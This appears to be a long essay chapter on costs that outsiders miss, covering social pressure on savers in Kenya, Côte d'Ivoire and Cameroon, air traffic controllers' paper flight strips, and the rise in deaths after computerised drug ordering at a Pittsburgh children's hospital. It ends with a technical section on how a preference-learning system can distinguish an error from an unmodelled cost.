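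The effect was much larger among women who had close relatives at the session. Being visible made them 42 percentage points more likely to invest 80 shillings or less, compared with seven percentage points for other women, an increase that could be due to chance. Having a husband there made no clear difference. Jakiela and Ozier did not randomly choose whose relatives came, so these women may have differed in other ways, but the effect remained when the researchers accounted for having relatives elsewhere in the village.

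They then estimated what share of visible income the women expected to lose to other people. Their model assumes noisy rationality and adds a tax on income that others can see. The best fit was a tax of 4.3% for women without close relatives at the session and 8.0% for women with them. The second estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, so the tax on those women may not really have been about twice as high.

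Secrecy was offered at a random price between 10 and 60 shillings. Of the 627 people who could afford it, 190 paid, giving up an average of 15% of their earnings to avoid a tax of 4% or 8%. Those who paid may have had the most demanding relatives and so faced a higher tax than this. The model gives everyone in a group the same tax rate, and it treats much of the apparent overpayment as random error. Dislike of attention doesn't seem to explain the payments, since anyone could ask a researcher to make the announcement, and the estimated dislike of announcing was close to zero among women.

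Men with 180 shillings did not hide them by investing less. Half invested 80 shillings or less when their investments were secret, compared with 45% when they were public. Jakiela and Ozier suggest that men may face less pressure, may spend more of their money in view of others, or may not have realised that a small investment would hide what they had received. Less pressure is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because men were about as willing as women to pay for secrecy. In *Show You the Money?*, an experiment with low-income urban couples elsewhere in Kenya, Hoel, Jain and Singh (2026) found that 26% of husbands and 36% of wives would give up income to hide their earnings from their spouse. But 31% of husbands and 20% of wives would pay to reveal theirs, so not everyone wants secrecy.

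### Savings that relatives could not reach

In *The Social Tax*, Carranza, Donald and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pressure that the Kenyan villagers faced over a small windfall for an afternoon also affects how much people work. They studied 474 full-time workers, nearly all women, who peeled cashew nuts in Côte d'Ivoire and were paid a fixed rate per kilogram. The workers gave 25% to 35% of their income to people outside their households, and 77% thought that someone who earned more by working harder would get more requests for help.

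The researchers offered a random group of workers a private savings account. Each worker chose a threshold at or above her usual earnings, and the factory deposited anything she earned beyond it. She could not withdraw the money for a fixed period, which was nine months in the main experiment. The account paid no interest, but 43% of the workers offered one accepted.

Attendance rose by 6.5%, from about 67% of working days to 71%, and earnings rose by 9.4%. These averages include the workers who declined the account. The attendance result is less certain than the earnings result. Because the groups' earnings already differed before the experiment, Carranza and colleagues compared how much each group's earnings changed.

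A locked account can also help people resist the temptation to spend, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 317 workers. Half were offered the private account again. The rest were offered an account with the same lock, but the bank would text people the worker knew shortly before she could withdraw the money. Workers who wanted a locked account only for self-discipline should have accepted either one, yet 60% accepted the private account and 14% the public one. Workers offered the private account earned 8.8% more than those offered the public one. Of the 110 who refused the public account and gave reasons, 96% expected it to bring more requests for money.

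The workers seem to have minded people knowing about money they still had, rather than simply disliking having the bank discuss their finances. When Carranza and colleagues offered some workers about three hours' pay to let the bank text their contacts about an account that had already closed, 88% agreed. However, the texts may have provoked more requests than usual, so the low demand for the public account may exaggerate the pressure that workers normally face.

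Consistent with the explanation, the private account raised earnings by about 15% among workers who often gave money to others but had no detectable effect among those who seldom did.

These workers told researchers that they could refuse a request without much trouble if they could credibly say they had no cash. The locked account left them with no cash to give, and a Cameroonian member's loan makes the same excuse believable even though she has savings. This supports her account of why she borrows, but neither experiment tested borrowing. A cooperative could test her explanation by offering confidential loans to randomly chosen members. If members with ample savings borrow to deter requests from relatives, they should have little use for a confidential loan. If they take one anyway, they are probably protecting their access to credit, disciplining themselves or making a mistake.

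### What an adviser would miss

An adviser or budgeting app with only the two balances to go on would recommend that the woman with the new roof repay the loan from her savings. She would save 48,000 francs in interest but could expect to give her brother 60,000 more, leaving her 12,000 worse off. The adviser would still count this as a success, because her accounts show the interest as a loss and the gift looks like her own choice.

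Asking her why she borrowed might lead to better advice. A private locked account could protect her savings for much less than 24% a year, if she could manage without the money until the account unlocked. Laureti suggests that lenders could charge less for loans backed by savings, since these borrowers rarely default. But if relatives knew about the cheaper rate, they could infer from her taking it that she had savings. SafeSave has tried an interest-free loan that requires every borrower to put half of it into savings that are hard to withdraw. Because the rule applies to everyone, taking the loan doesn't show whether a borrower is richer or poorer. As of 2013, nobody had rigorously tested whether this design helped.

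The advice also affects her brother, who may one day have to help her under the same norm that makes her give to him. In *The Economic Consequences of Mutual Help in Extended Families*, Baland, Bonjean and colleagues found that older siblings in western Cameroon usually support younger ones early in life, and the younger ones help in return when the older ones have children. For families without good access to credit or insurance, this arrangement provides some of both. A woman who avoids a request may be refusing to repay help she received years ago.

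In the example, her brother can expect to receive 60,000 francs less, of which she keeps 12,000 and the cooperative gets 48,000 in interest. Carranza and colleagues avoided most of this conflict by letting workers lock away only additional earnings. The workers took home about as much cash as before, and their gifts to other households did not measurably fall. Pretending to be poor, by contrast, protects money a member already has, so if it works, somebody usually gets less help. It can also hurt members who really are poor, because the more often people with savings borrow, the less a relative will believe anyone who says she is in debt and has nothing to give.

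## Air traffic controllers who kept paper strips

Unlike the savers in Cameroon, who deliberately hid their reasons, air traffic controllers had nothing to hide. For decades they wrote on paper strips in front of the engineers who wanted to computerise their work, but the two groups disagreed about what the strips were for.

A *flight strip* is a narrow piece of paper that carries one aircraft's flight plan. Each controller is responsible for a block of airspace called a *sector*. A computer prints an aircraft's strip a few minutes before it reaches her sector, and she puts the strip in a rack near the radar screen and writes on it during the flight. Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?* describes a strip for an Air France flight from Bordeaux to Paris. The controller had circled the code for Orly airport, which makes it easy to pick out the aircraft that will land there. A new altitude of 25,000 feet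 was written below the original 31,000 and underlined to record that the pilot had agreed to it. An arrow served as a reminder that the aircraft was descending.

Much of this writing looks redundant. Truitt, Durso and colleagues point out in *Reduced Posting and Marking of Flight Progress Strips* (2000) that American controllers recorded much of the same information elsewhere, by typing it into a computer or speaking on a taped radio channel. In a benchmark model that counts only the information on the strip, writing it again takes time and adds nothing. French engineers who designed replacements also thought strips mattered because of the information printed on them. In Paris, though, some altitude changes existed only in the controllers' handwriting. The engineers wanted those changes in the computer too, but the controllers didn't want to stop and type them.

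### What the paper did in Paris

In the 1990s Mackay spent four months with a team of controllers at Athis-Mons, a centre near Paris that handles aircraft flying between airports over about a fifth of France. She made timed notes on more than 100 hours of work and filmed almost half of it.

The strips helped the controllers remember. Putting each new strip in the rack by hand made a controller notice the flight. Controllers held a strip in one hand as a reminder to deal with it next, and pushed strips sideways in the rack to mark a possible conflict between aircraft. They also checked every aircraft in turn, on the radar and then on its strip, even when they had only one aircraft to handle. Several distrusted software that would take over this routine at busy times, because they feared they would stop paying attention at quiet times.

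Controllers also use a strip's position to show colleagues what needs doing. Two or three controllers normally work together. One talks to the pilots, while another, the planner, organises the incoming flights. If a new flight can wait, the planner keeps its strip out of her colleague's sight. If it will need attention soon, she moves the strip to the edge of his vision, and if it is urgent, she lays it on top of his rack. He can pick it up at his next pause, and she doesn't have to interrupt him while he is talking to a pilot. When traffic grows and the team divides its sectors between two desks, whoever picks up a strip takes responsibility for that aircraft, and everyone nearby can see who has it.

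Controllers coming on duty could read the state of the traffic from the rack of strips. Most touched every strip and rearranged some, and they rarely needed more than a minute before directing aircraft.

Paper strips also remained usable when the printers broke down, which happened fairly often, because the controllers then wrote them by hand. They handwrote strips too for planes carrying parachutists, which file no regular flight plan and may stay in the air for several hours.

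Mackay also visited seven other control rooms in France and the Netherlands. She chose Maastricht because she had heard it had got rid of paper strips. Her host, who was not a controller, told her the staff had moved to electronic ones. Over two days she saw only one person use the electronic strips, a student taking his qualifying test. The others ignored them because they rearranged themselves, "making them useless". Every controller there wrote notes on a pad made from the backs of old strips. One said she didn't always reread her notes, but writing them helped her remember what she had decided.

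At the Amsterdam approach centre, which guides aircraft in to land, another host said that controllers no longer wrote on their strips. He gave Mackay about 50 used strips, and 80% had writing on them. If a manager there had scrapped the strips because he believed nobody wrote on them, he would have ended a practice he didn't know about.

These visits are good evidence that controllers find paper useful, but weaker evidence that safety depends on it. Mackay did not compare how many mistakes controllers made with and without strips, and she says the safety benefits are largely unmeasured. The Paris controllers wrote least when traffic was most complex, which is when they had the most to remember, although they kept touching the strips. Strips can also go missing. One student put a strip in his pocket when he was busy and then couldn't remember where it was.

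Controllers were a powerful workforce, and they may also have defended their old tools in order to be paid for giving them up. In 1965 French controllers demanded and got a bonus for using a new keyboard, which one of them said they would never have used otherwise. But *Reinventing the Familiar* (Mackay, Fayard and colleagues, 1998) reports that the Paris team included many computer enthusiasts, and calls the team's caution "a rational response". It argues that designers think about what a new system will add, while controllers also have to consider what they will lose. The researchers weren't entirely neutral, since they were developing a rival design that kept the paper and linked it to a computer.

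For that design, they sorted the controllers' notes into those for the writer alone, those for colleagues, and those for the legal record. A computer doesn't need to interpret a private reminder, and it can pass a note to a colleague as a picture. Only the few notes that other software relies on have to become data. The Paris team was willing to write for colleagues but refused to write anything solely for the computer.

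### Taking the strips away

While Mackay was asking what the strips did, psychologists in the United States were testing whether controllers could manage without them. The British researcher V. David Hopkin had warned that controllers would remember less if a computer handled the strips, because people remember what they do themselves better than what is done for them.

Vortac, Edwards and colleagues (1994), in *Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control*, tested this on 20 instructors at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) academy. Half used strips as usual. The researchers gave the other half strips with only four of the normal 31 items of information, glued the strip holders together, and did not let them write on the strips or touch them.

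An expert who watched them work rated the two groups about the same. The restricted group remembered the positions of at least as many aircraft and was better at remembering what it still had to do. Three times during the session, a pilot made a request before entering the sector, when the controller could not yet grant it. The restricted group remembered to grant more of these requests later. Vortac and colleagues suggest that looking after the strips takes up attention that controllers could use for planning.

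The restricted group did worse on one measure, however. It finished a separate session with an average of 1.1 more route changes still to make, so its members may have been slower to see that an aircraft needed rerouting. They may simply have been unused to the arrangement, but Vortac and colleagues treat the result as a reason for caution, because even a slight decline in a controller's performance could be catastrophic.

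In *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips*, Albright, Truitt and colleagues (1996) removed the strips completely. Twenty working controllers from the Atlanta centre each handled simulated traffic for 25 minutes with strips and 25 minutes with only a notepad.

| Average per session | With strips | Without strips |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent watching the radar | 14.2 minutes | 19.0 minutes |
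| Flight plans called up on the computer | 5.8 | 22.4 |
| Time taken to grant a pilot's request | 24 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Mental demand (0 to 9.6, rated by the controller) | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Actions still to be taken at the end | 18.9 | 17.0 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the last two could be due to chance. An expert's ratings of the controllers' work did not differ significantly. The controllers made up for the missing strips by looking up flight plans on the computer almost four times as often, which probably explains why pilots waited 11 seconds longer for an answer. They wrote very little on the notepads. Although they rated the strips as more useful than the notepad, 11 of the 20 preferred working without strips, most often because they found them cumbersome.

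These results count against the strongest version of Hopkin's warning. If handling strips were essential to a controller's memory, removing them should have caused visible harm, even in 25 minutes. Strips also reduced the time the Atlanta controllers spent watching the radar by 4.7 minutes a session, or more than 11 minutes an hour.

### What a simulator session can miss

The people in both experiments worked alone, so nobody could use a strip to show a colleague what was urgent. Truitt and colleagues partly addressed this by testing 48 controllers in Cleveland and Jacksonville, some of them in teams. The controllers could remove a strip once they had an aircraft on radar and in radio contact, and they didn't have to write down anything they had recorded elsewhere.

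Each session included an event that would normally call for a strip, such as an aircraft flying at the wrong altitude. Under the new rules, controllers used fewer strips and wrote on them less, with no measurable harm to performance, workload, team communication or briefings to the next controller. Most preferred the new rules. But Truitt and colleagues did not balance the order of the old and new rules, so practice may have affected the comparison. The controllers could also keep any strip they wanted, and they may have kept the ones that mattered most to the team.

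None of these results shows what happens when the computer fails. The expert in Atlanta used a standard form on which the line for recovering from equipment failures and emergencies is marked "not applicable". The controllers had managed without strips by asking the computer for flight plans, which they could not have done if it had stopped working. Truitt and colleagues accept that recording things twice can be very useful when a system fails, but argue that in a highly reliable system it may only add to the work.

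A longer experiment of the same kind would hardly help. Twenty 25-minute sessions without strips total eight hours and 20 minutes, so if the flight-plan computer failed once in every 2,000 hours, the researchers would have about one chance in 240 of seeing a failure. A farmer in Scania had to wait years for a drought to find out whether his scattered strips of land protected him, but researchers with a simulator can switch the computer off whenever they like. They could switch it off 15 minutes into sessions with and without strips, then count how many aircraft came too close together and measure how long the controllers took to work out where each aircraft was going.

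Researchers can only stage failures they have thought of, so even a good set of tests leaves some risk. Mackay's fieldwork helps them think of more. Someone who had watched Parisian controllers write out strips by hand during a printer fault would know to test a breakdown.

The controllers' experience matters too. The Atlanta controllers had worked with strips for years and might have got better at working without them after a few weeks. But controllers trained only on screens may find it much harder to fall back on paper in an emergency. Neither effect would appear within 25 minutes.

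If the paper does help in a breakdown, it is a safety margin that controllers have to work to maintain even when nothing breaks. There might be a way to get the same protection with less work. For example, a printer with its own power supply could produce a fresh set of strips every few minutes, and controllers would need to write on them only if the screens failed. That would preserve the record, but not the reminders or the signals between colleagues.

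In *The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic*, Durso, Batsakes and colleagues (2004) counted controllers' uses of strips during real operations. They advised designers to consider both frequency and importance when deciding which functions to rebuild first. Ranking by frequency alone would put a backup for rare failures at the bottom.

### How the fears turned out

Mackay predicted that radical changes to controllers' working practices would almost certainly overlook some hidden safety factors and would probably create dangerous situations. *The Coordinative Functions of Flight Strips* (Berndtsson and Normark, 1999), a study of the Copenhagen control centre, was more hopeful. It concluded that further computerisation could succeed if it preserved the ways the old tools helped people coordinate.

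Digital strips have since replaced paper in European centres that control lower airspace. Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger (2020), in *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems*, knew of no study that had checked the earlier predictions, so they observed and questioned controllers at work.

Huber and colleagues found that controllers document their decisions faster with digital strips than with paper, contrary to the fear that computers would slow down record-keeping. The radio still places a heavy load on them. Controllers also still pick up unspoken information from radio conversations, combine it with cues from several displays, and sometimes do more for a pilot than the standard procedure requires. The software has not made all controllers work alike, since some use it in the standard way and others tinker.

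Digital strips lack some of the advantages of paper. A controller can't hold one in her hand as a reminder, lay it across a colleague's desk, or write on it when the power is off. The cues she needs are now scattered over several displays, which suggests the screens have not fully replaced the single rack that everyone could read. Huber and colleagues think designers should pay more attention to this kind of tacit information. Their main findings include nothing like the dangerous situations Mackay predicted, but observing ordinary work is a poor way to measure the risk of a rare accident.

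Mackay's warnings may have failed as predictions because people acted on them. If designers rebuilt the functions she listed, her list would have helped make the change smooth. It is hard to know how often this happened, and in the 1990s Mackay saw no sign that designers were using such research. At least some of the changes were cautious. NATS's *Making paper strips digital* (2017) describes a "very gradual" replacement of the paper strips that controllers were still using to manage the crowded airspace over London. A slow change gives controllers time to notice what is missing while they can still go back to paper.

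Paper strips have not disappeared. In *Back to the Future*, Domogala (2024) describes coming across a company selling them, along with plastic holders, among the stands for AI tools at a trade fair in Geneva.

American airport towers are only now switching to electronic strips. Tower controllers used to hand, or sometimes throw, a paper strip from one desk to the next as the aircraft moved from gate to runway. One told Mackay about a strip that fell on the floor, which the receiving controller didn't notice straight away. AVweb's *Electronic Flight Strips Introduced at DCA Tower* reports that the FAA's electronic strips let all the desks in a tower share the same information, so controllers using them don't have to pass along a paper strip that could be dropped.

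The Department of Transportation OIG, the office that audits the FAA, found that the programme was almost three years late and that rising costs had led the FAA to cut the number of sites from 89 to 49. The auditors also told the FAA to fix problems with how the system presents critical flight information to controllers, and to check whether training needed more exercises based on realistic situations. The FAA agreed to do both.

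It has since gone back to the larger plan. Flying's *DOT Upgrades ATC Tech at Washington National* quotes the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, as saying in February 2026 that controllers had been asking for electronic strips "for years". He was announcing the switch at Washington National Airport, so he is not the best witness, but the demand he described is very different from the resistance in Paris. According to the FAA, 15 airports had the system that month. The FAA's *Electronic Flight Strips Roll Out in Louisville* (2026) puts the number at 21 in late August, and 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta airport gets major air traffic control upgrade* (2026) reports that Atlanta became the 26th in October.

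The FAA now intends to equip 89 towers by the end of 2028, so it has to convert 63 more in 26 months, or about 2.4 a month. It came close to that rate in the nine weeks before Atlanta, when it converted five, but it converted only six in the six months before that.

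## A children's hospital that replaced its way of ordering drugs

Unlike London's air traffic controllers, who gave up paper gradually, the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh replaced its paper drug orders in six days. In October 2002 the hospital introduced *computerised physician order entry*, in which doctors enter prescriptions and other instructions on a screen instead of writing them by hand, to reduce medical errors and deaths. Over the next five months, children transferred from other hospitals died at more than twice the earlier rate.

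The hospital's own doctors, Han, Carcillo and colleagues, reported the increase in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (2005). They had set out to test whether the new system saved lives.

### Why handwritten orders looked unsafe

A hospital team collected more than 1,000 patients a year from other hospitals. In an interview, *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), Joseph Carcillo, who co-wrote the study, described how staff used to treat them. A doctor could write an order in seconds, and a nurse could go to a dispensing machine and make up the drug right away. Doctors could also write orders while the child was still travelling, so important drugs were ready on arrival. The doctor and nurse were both at the bedside and could talk as the child's condition changed.

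Ferranti, Horvath and colleagues (2011), in *Using a computerized provider order entry system*, explain that doctors must calculate a child's dose from weight, age and illness, and that tenfold overdoses are a common and serious mistake. If a baby weighing 7 kg needs 1 mg of a drug per kilogram, one misplaced decimal point turns 7 mg into 70 mg. Most drug injuries to children in hospital begin with the order, and the smallest and sickest patients are most at risk. When a nurse prepares a drug on the spot, a pharmacist has little chance to notice a mistake.

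A computer can check the dose and warn about dangerous combinations before anyone prepares the drug. A later meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, pooled 16 studies, none of them on children, and found about half as many medication errors with computerised orders as with paper.

In this benchmark model, the best way to order drugs is the one that produces the fewest errors. The model leaves out how long the patient waits. For most patients a few extra minutes make no difference, but a child in shock may not be able to wait that long.

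### What changed in six days

The hospital changed much more than the way doctors wrote orders. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006), a letter to the journal that published the study, lists the other changes that came with the software. The hospital stopped accepting orders until the child was physically present and registered. It moved drug dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one. Doctors and nurses were further apart while orders were prepared, and staff throughout the hospital took on new roles to support the system.

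*Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome* (Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues, 2011) summarises an expert commentary on how these changes slowed treatment. An order took one to two minutes to enter, and the wireless network was slow at busy times. Intensive care nurses spent much of their time at computers, away from their patients.

| | Before October 2002 | Afterwards |
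|---|---|---|
| First orders | Before the child arrived | After arrival and registration |
| Time to write one order | Seconds | One to two minutes |
| Source of urgent drugs | Dispensing machine near the bed | Central pharmacy |
| Steps between order and drug | Nurse made up the drug | Nurse activated the order, then a pharmacist reviewed and processed it |
| Doctor and nurse | Together at the bedside | Often at separate computers |

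Carcillo had expected to type orders straight into the computer, but entering orders for a child coming into intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks. If the first drug made the child worse, the doctor could not immediately order another, because the system locked the record while the pharmacist was using it.

The hospital also started without working *order sets*, which let a doctor select all the usual orders for a condition at once. Suppose a child in shock needs eight orders. At 90 seconds each, the doctor takes 12 minutes to enter them. She can't start until someone has registered the child, and each drug still has to come from the pharmacy.

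Letting staff bypass the software in emergencies would have avoided much of this delay. Carcillo thought this would be ideal but expected the hospital to reply that if staff could bypass the system, it shouldn't have the system at all. According to The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006), the hospital wanted to be among the first American children's hospitals to use the system for 100% of orders. Any order placed outside the system, even in an emergency, would have counted against that goal.

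### Fewer drug errors and more deaths

Han and colleagues compared the 13 months before the change with the five months after it. The death rate among transferred children rose from 2.80% (39 of 1,394) to 6.57% (36 of 548). At the earlier rate, about 15 of those 548 children would have died, about 21 fewer than did.

Han and colleagues adjusted for other factors that predict death, in case the children in the second period were sicker. They reported the result as an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) after the change with the odds before it. In the raw counts, the odds were 2.4 times as high after the change. After adjustment, they were 3.28 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). The increase was therefore not due to any difference in illness that the researchers had measured.

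Treatment had also become slower. Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005) quotes the researchers as saying that before the change, staff generally gave antibiotics and other drugs within recommended times. Afterwards, fewer than half of the patients received critical antibiotics and circulation-supporting infusions on time. Delay is therefore a plausible cause of the deaths, but this evidence doesn't show how many of the children would have lived with faster treatment.

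The new system succeeded by the hospital's original measure, because drug injuries fell. *The introduction of computerized physician order entry and change management* (Upperman, Staley and Friend, 2005), published in the same journal a month before Han and colleagues' article, describes the system's introduction as successful. Eugene Wiener, a doctor who defended the system, told reporters "I don't believe a single patient died because of this", according to Fierce Healthcare's *SPOTLIGHT*. He pointed out that medication errors had fallen every year. But an order can be free of errors and still arrive too late, so the fall in errors doesn't refute Han and colleagues' findings.

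The hospital also said that the system had shortened drug delivery times, according to Health Imaging's *Cerner to make EHR a reality at Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh*. The average across all patients could have improved even if the few critically ill children, who most needed speed, waited longer. Doctors on ordinary wards no longer had to get a paper order to the pharmacy, but doctors in intensive care had lost the dispensing machine near the bed.

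### Whether the software was to blame

Han and colleagues acknowledged that their study could not establish cause and effect. It had no comparison group, so anything else that changed at the hospital that autumn could have contributed to the deaths. They studied only transferred children, who depend more than most patients on fast treatment, so the result doesn't show that deaths rose across the hospital.

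The second period also covered just one winter, while the first covered a full year. The Hospitalist reports that deaths were still higher when the researchers compared matching five-month periods, so the season is an unlikely explanation.

Five months may be too short to tell lasting harm from the difficulty of learning a new system. Christopher Longhurst, who later led the introduction of a similar system at Stanford, said in a 2011 interview, Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety*, that all of the increase in Pittsburgh came from the first three months. If so, the staff may have become faster at using the software, or the hospital may have repaired its broken routines. Healthcare Innovation reports that James Levin and his colleagues in Pittsburgh worked to find the causes and reversed the increase. The hospital eventually had 610 order sets.

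The most important criticism is that the hospital changed its policies and its software together. If it had kept handwritten orders but refused to accept them until a child was registered, and had moved all its drugs to the central pharmacy, children would still have waited longer. A hospital could also install the software and still keep drugs near the bed for emergencies. On this view, much of the harm came from removing routines whose time savings nobody had counted as a benefit.

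The software may still be partly to blame. The clicks, locked records and frozen screens were faults in the system or in how the hospital had set it up. Han and colleagues measured the combined effect of all the changes, so their data can't show how many deaths were due to each one. The evidence for blaming the lost routines is what staff said about the delays and what happened at hospitals that kept more of their routines.

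The staff might not have been able to warn the hospital. More than nine in ten transferred children survived in both periods, so a doctor who prepared orders early would seldom have known that doing so had saved a particular child. If asked why she did it, she might have said only that it was quicker.

### Hospitals that learned from Pittsburgh

Seattle Children's Hospital introduced the same system in 2003, after its leaders met their counterparts in Pittsburgh to work out what had gone wrong. According to a summary of the study by Del Beccaro and colleagues, the hospital prepared order sets and found other ways to speed up ordering. It kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency and stressed that doctors and nurses still needed to talk face to face.

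*Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared deaths in the Seattle hospital's intensive care unit in the 13 months before and the 13 months after the change. Among all 2,533 patients, the death rate fell from 4.22% to 3.46%. Among the 284 children transferred from other hospitals, it fell from 9.6% to 6.29%. Neither fall was statistically significant.

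In Seattle, 12 of the 125 children transferred before the change died, as did 10 of the 159 transferred after it. If the odds of death had risen as much as in Pittsburgh, about 41 of those 159 would have died. Seattle's figures are therefore good evidence against an increase that large, but they don't rule out a rise of up to about 50% in the odds.

Stanford's children's hospital made a similar change in November 2007. Longhurst, Parast and colleagues (2010), in *Decrease in hospital-wide mortality rate after implementation*, compared 80,063 discharges before the change with 17,432 after it. The adjusted death rate fell by 20%, equivalent to 36 fewer deaths over 18 months. The confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 40%, so the true fall could have been very small.

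The software may not have caused the result, either. In Stanford's announcement of the study, Friedman (2010) quotes Longhurst as saying that it found a correlation, not cause and effect. At about the same time, the hospital had changed its intensive care staffing, created teams to respond quickly when a patient deteriorated, and started a training programme for new nurses. Similar simultaneous changes make Pittsburgh's result hard to interpret, so a reader who discounts one study for this reason should also discount the other.

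Stanford's staff gave urgent drugs 20% sooner after an order than before, and deaths fell. Longhurst said there was no statistically significant change in harm from medication, which was already rare because the hospital had good order sets on paper. In Pittsburgh, deaths rose even though drug injuries fell. Deaths moved in the same direction as waiting times at both hospitals, as one would expect if speed mattered more than errors for the sickest children. Two hospitals are too few to establish this, and Longhurst offers faster treatment only as a possible reason for the fall in deaths at Stanford.

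At a hospital in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, Al-Dorzi and colleagues found no measurable change in deaths among intensive care patients, who were mostly adults, after the switch to computer ordering. The staff had spent a year converting their paper order sets for the computer, and the hospital did not change how it registered transferred patients. The researchers suggest that a new system shows little benefit where the paper routines were already good.

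| Hospital | Patients studied | Deaths before | Deaths after | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Transferred children | 2.80% | 6.57% | Odds of death 3.28 times as high |
| Seattle | Children in intensive care | 4.22% | 3.46% | No significant change |
| Stanford | All inpatients except maternity | 1.01% | 0.72% | Death rate 20% lower |
| Riyadh | Intensive care patients aged 12 and over | 23.4% | 20.8% | No significant change |

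The different death rates show how different the patients were. In late 2006, seven experts concluded in *Impact of CPOE on Mortality Rates* that the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies were "not contradictory, but almost non-comparable". They thought the outcome often depends more on the organisation than on the technology.

Seattle's experience disproves Carcillo's broadest claim, that this technology can't work for patients who need many drugs quickly. It doesn't prove that the emergency route or the bedside conversations made the difference, because Seattle did several things differently at once, and its staff, patients and computer network differed from Pittsburgh's in ways nobody measured. To find out which routines mattered, hospitals would have to introduce the same software with and without them, choosing at random which wards kept the emergency route.

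Deaths may also have risen at hospitals that never reported it. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* reviewed 54 results and found a significant fall in mortality in 23, no significant effect in 29 and a significant increase in only two. But a hospital has little reason to publicise an increase. Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006), in *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation"*, praised the Pittsburgh doctors for their courage in reporting one, and wrote that setbacks with such systems were "all too common".

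Some hospitals have studied their old routines before replacing them, consistent with the rule known as Chesterton's fence. At Duke University Hospital, intensive care nurses carried pocket cards with suggested doses of the drugs they used most. Ferranti and colleagues required the designers of Duke's system to build in dosing advice for every drug on the cards, including drugs that doctors seldom ordered. The hospital introduced the system on its general children's wards in January 2007 and reached the newborn intensive care unit 14 months later.

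Even careful preparation can miss something, so a hospital also needs to notice harm quickly, and counting deaths alone is a slow way to do that. Pittsburgh admitted about 110 transferred children a month. Three of them would have died at the old death rate and seven at the new one. With an average of three deaths a month, seven or more would occur by chance about once every two years, so one such month would have been weak evidence of harm. Late antibiotics would have been obvious much sooner, because they affected far more children. Stanford's board tracked both deaths and the time from an urgent order to its result. Longhurst said it included deaths because of what had happened in Pittsburgh.

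## How a learning system can tell a mistake from a missing cost

A program that learns what people want often has only a record of their choices, without outcome data like the deaths the hospitals could count or the energy bills the researchers in Michigan could read. It then has to compare how probable that record would be if the choices were mistakes with how probable it would be if the program had missed a cost.

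Most such programs start from noisy rationality, which treats choices as partly random but tilted towards better options. For a choice between A and B, the formula is:

P(B) = exp(β × U(B)) / [exp(β × U(A)) + exp(β × U(B))]

P(B) is the chance that the person picks B, U(A) and U(B) are what the options are worth to her, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she makes fewer mistakes. P(B) depends only on the difference in value between the options, so if A is better by D units, P(B) is 1 / [1 + exp(β × D)].

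Suppose the benchmark model rates the commuter's short route two units better than her detour, and β is 1. If she takes the detour only through random error, she chooses it with probability 0.12. If the left turn on the short route costs her four units that the benchmark omits, the detour is actually two units better, and she chooses it with probability 0.88. Each trip by the detour is therefore about 7.4 times as probable under the hidden cost as under random error.

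If the system starts with a probability of 0.1 for the hidden cost, the odds are 1 to 9. Each detour multiplies these odds by 7.4, so the probability rises to 0.45 after one detour, 0.86 after two and 0.98 after three.

This rapid rise depends on two assumptions. The first is the starting probability. A system that began at 0.01 would reach only 0.80 after three trips. The second is that she makes a fresh decision each morning. If she chose the detour once and has followed it out of habit since, three trips provide little more evidence than one, and the probability should stay near 0.45.

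### A bias that predicts the same choices

Noise is easier to rule out than a fixed bias. Suppose the commuter wrongly believes that the short route is slow, and this belief shifts her choice towards the detour by four units. The bias then gives the detour a probability of 0.88, the same as the hidden cost does. Seeing her repeat the choice therefore rules out noise but doesn't change how likely the bias is relative to the hidden cost.

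To tell the false belief from the missing cost, the system needs a setting without the cost, such as the junction with a new left-turn arrow. There, only the false belief would keep her on the detour. The table starts with a probability of 80% for noise and 10% for each of the other explanations.

| Explanation | After three detours | Then three short trips with the arrow | Or three more detours with the arrow |
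|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.0% | 1.9% | Under 0.1% |
| Hidden cost | 49.5% | 97.8% | 0.2% |
| Bias | 49.5% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

A single short trip after the change would raise the probability of a hidden cost to 87%, while a thousand more detours before the change would have left it at 50%.

A learning system can test for a missing cost in settings where that cost varies. Experimenters can create the variation, as in Kenya, where a lottery decided whose investments relatives would hear about. The variation can also occur naturally. Supermarket managers' early orders varied with case size and shelf space, which affect how much handling work each product needs.

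The arrow works as a test only because the example assumes that the bias stays the same when the cost disappears. If the commuter's bias appeared only at junctions without an arrow, the bias and the hidden cost would predict the same trips in both settings, and the system again could not tell which one explains them.

The commuter is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't determine both a person's goals and her reasoning. They describe a person as a goal R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any goal into behaviour. The system observes only the behaviour, π, and looks for pairs that satisfy p(R) = π. For any goal, some planner fits, because a planner can ignore the goal and always produce π. Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since π can already include what she would do in all of them.

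A system that acts for someone while assuming nothing about how well she reasons can fall far short of the best it could have done for her. This shortfall is its *regret*. Whatever the system does, her behaviour is consistent with some goal for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible under any policy and any goal.

Preferring the simplest account doesn't solve this, even if "simplest" means describable by the shortest computer program. Any account that reproduces the commuter's behaviour must contain roughly enough information to specify that behaviour. An absurd account, such as a planner that produces her trips while she wants nothing, contains little else. The sensible account is longer because it must also separate her goals from her biases. A designer could invent a programming language in which the sensible account is shortest, but only by building the answer into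 the language.

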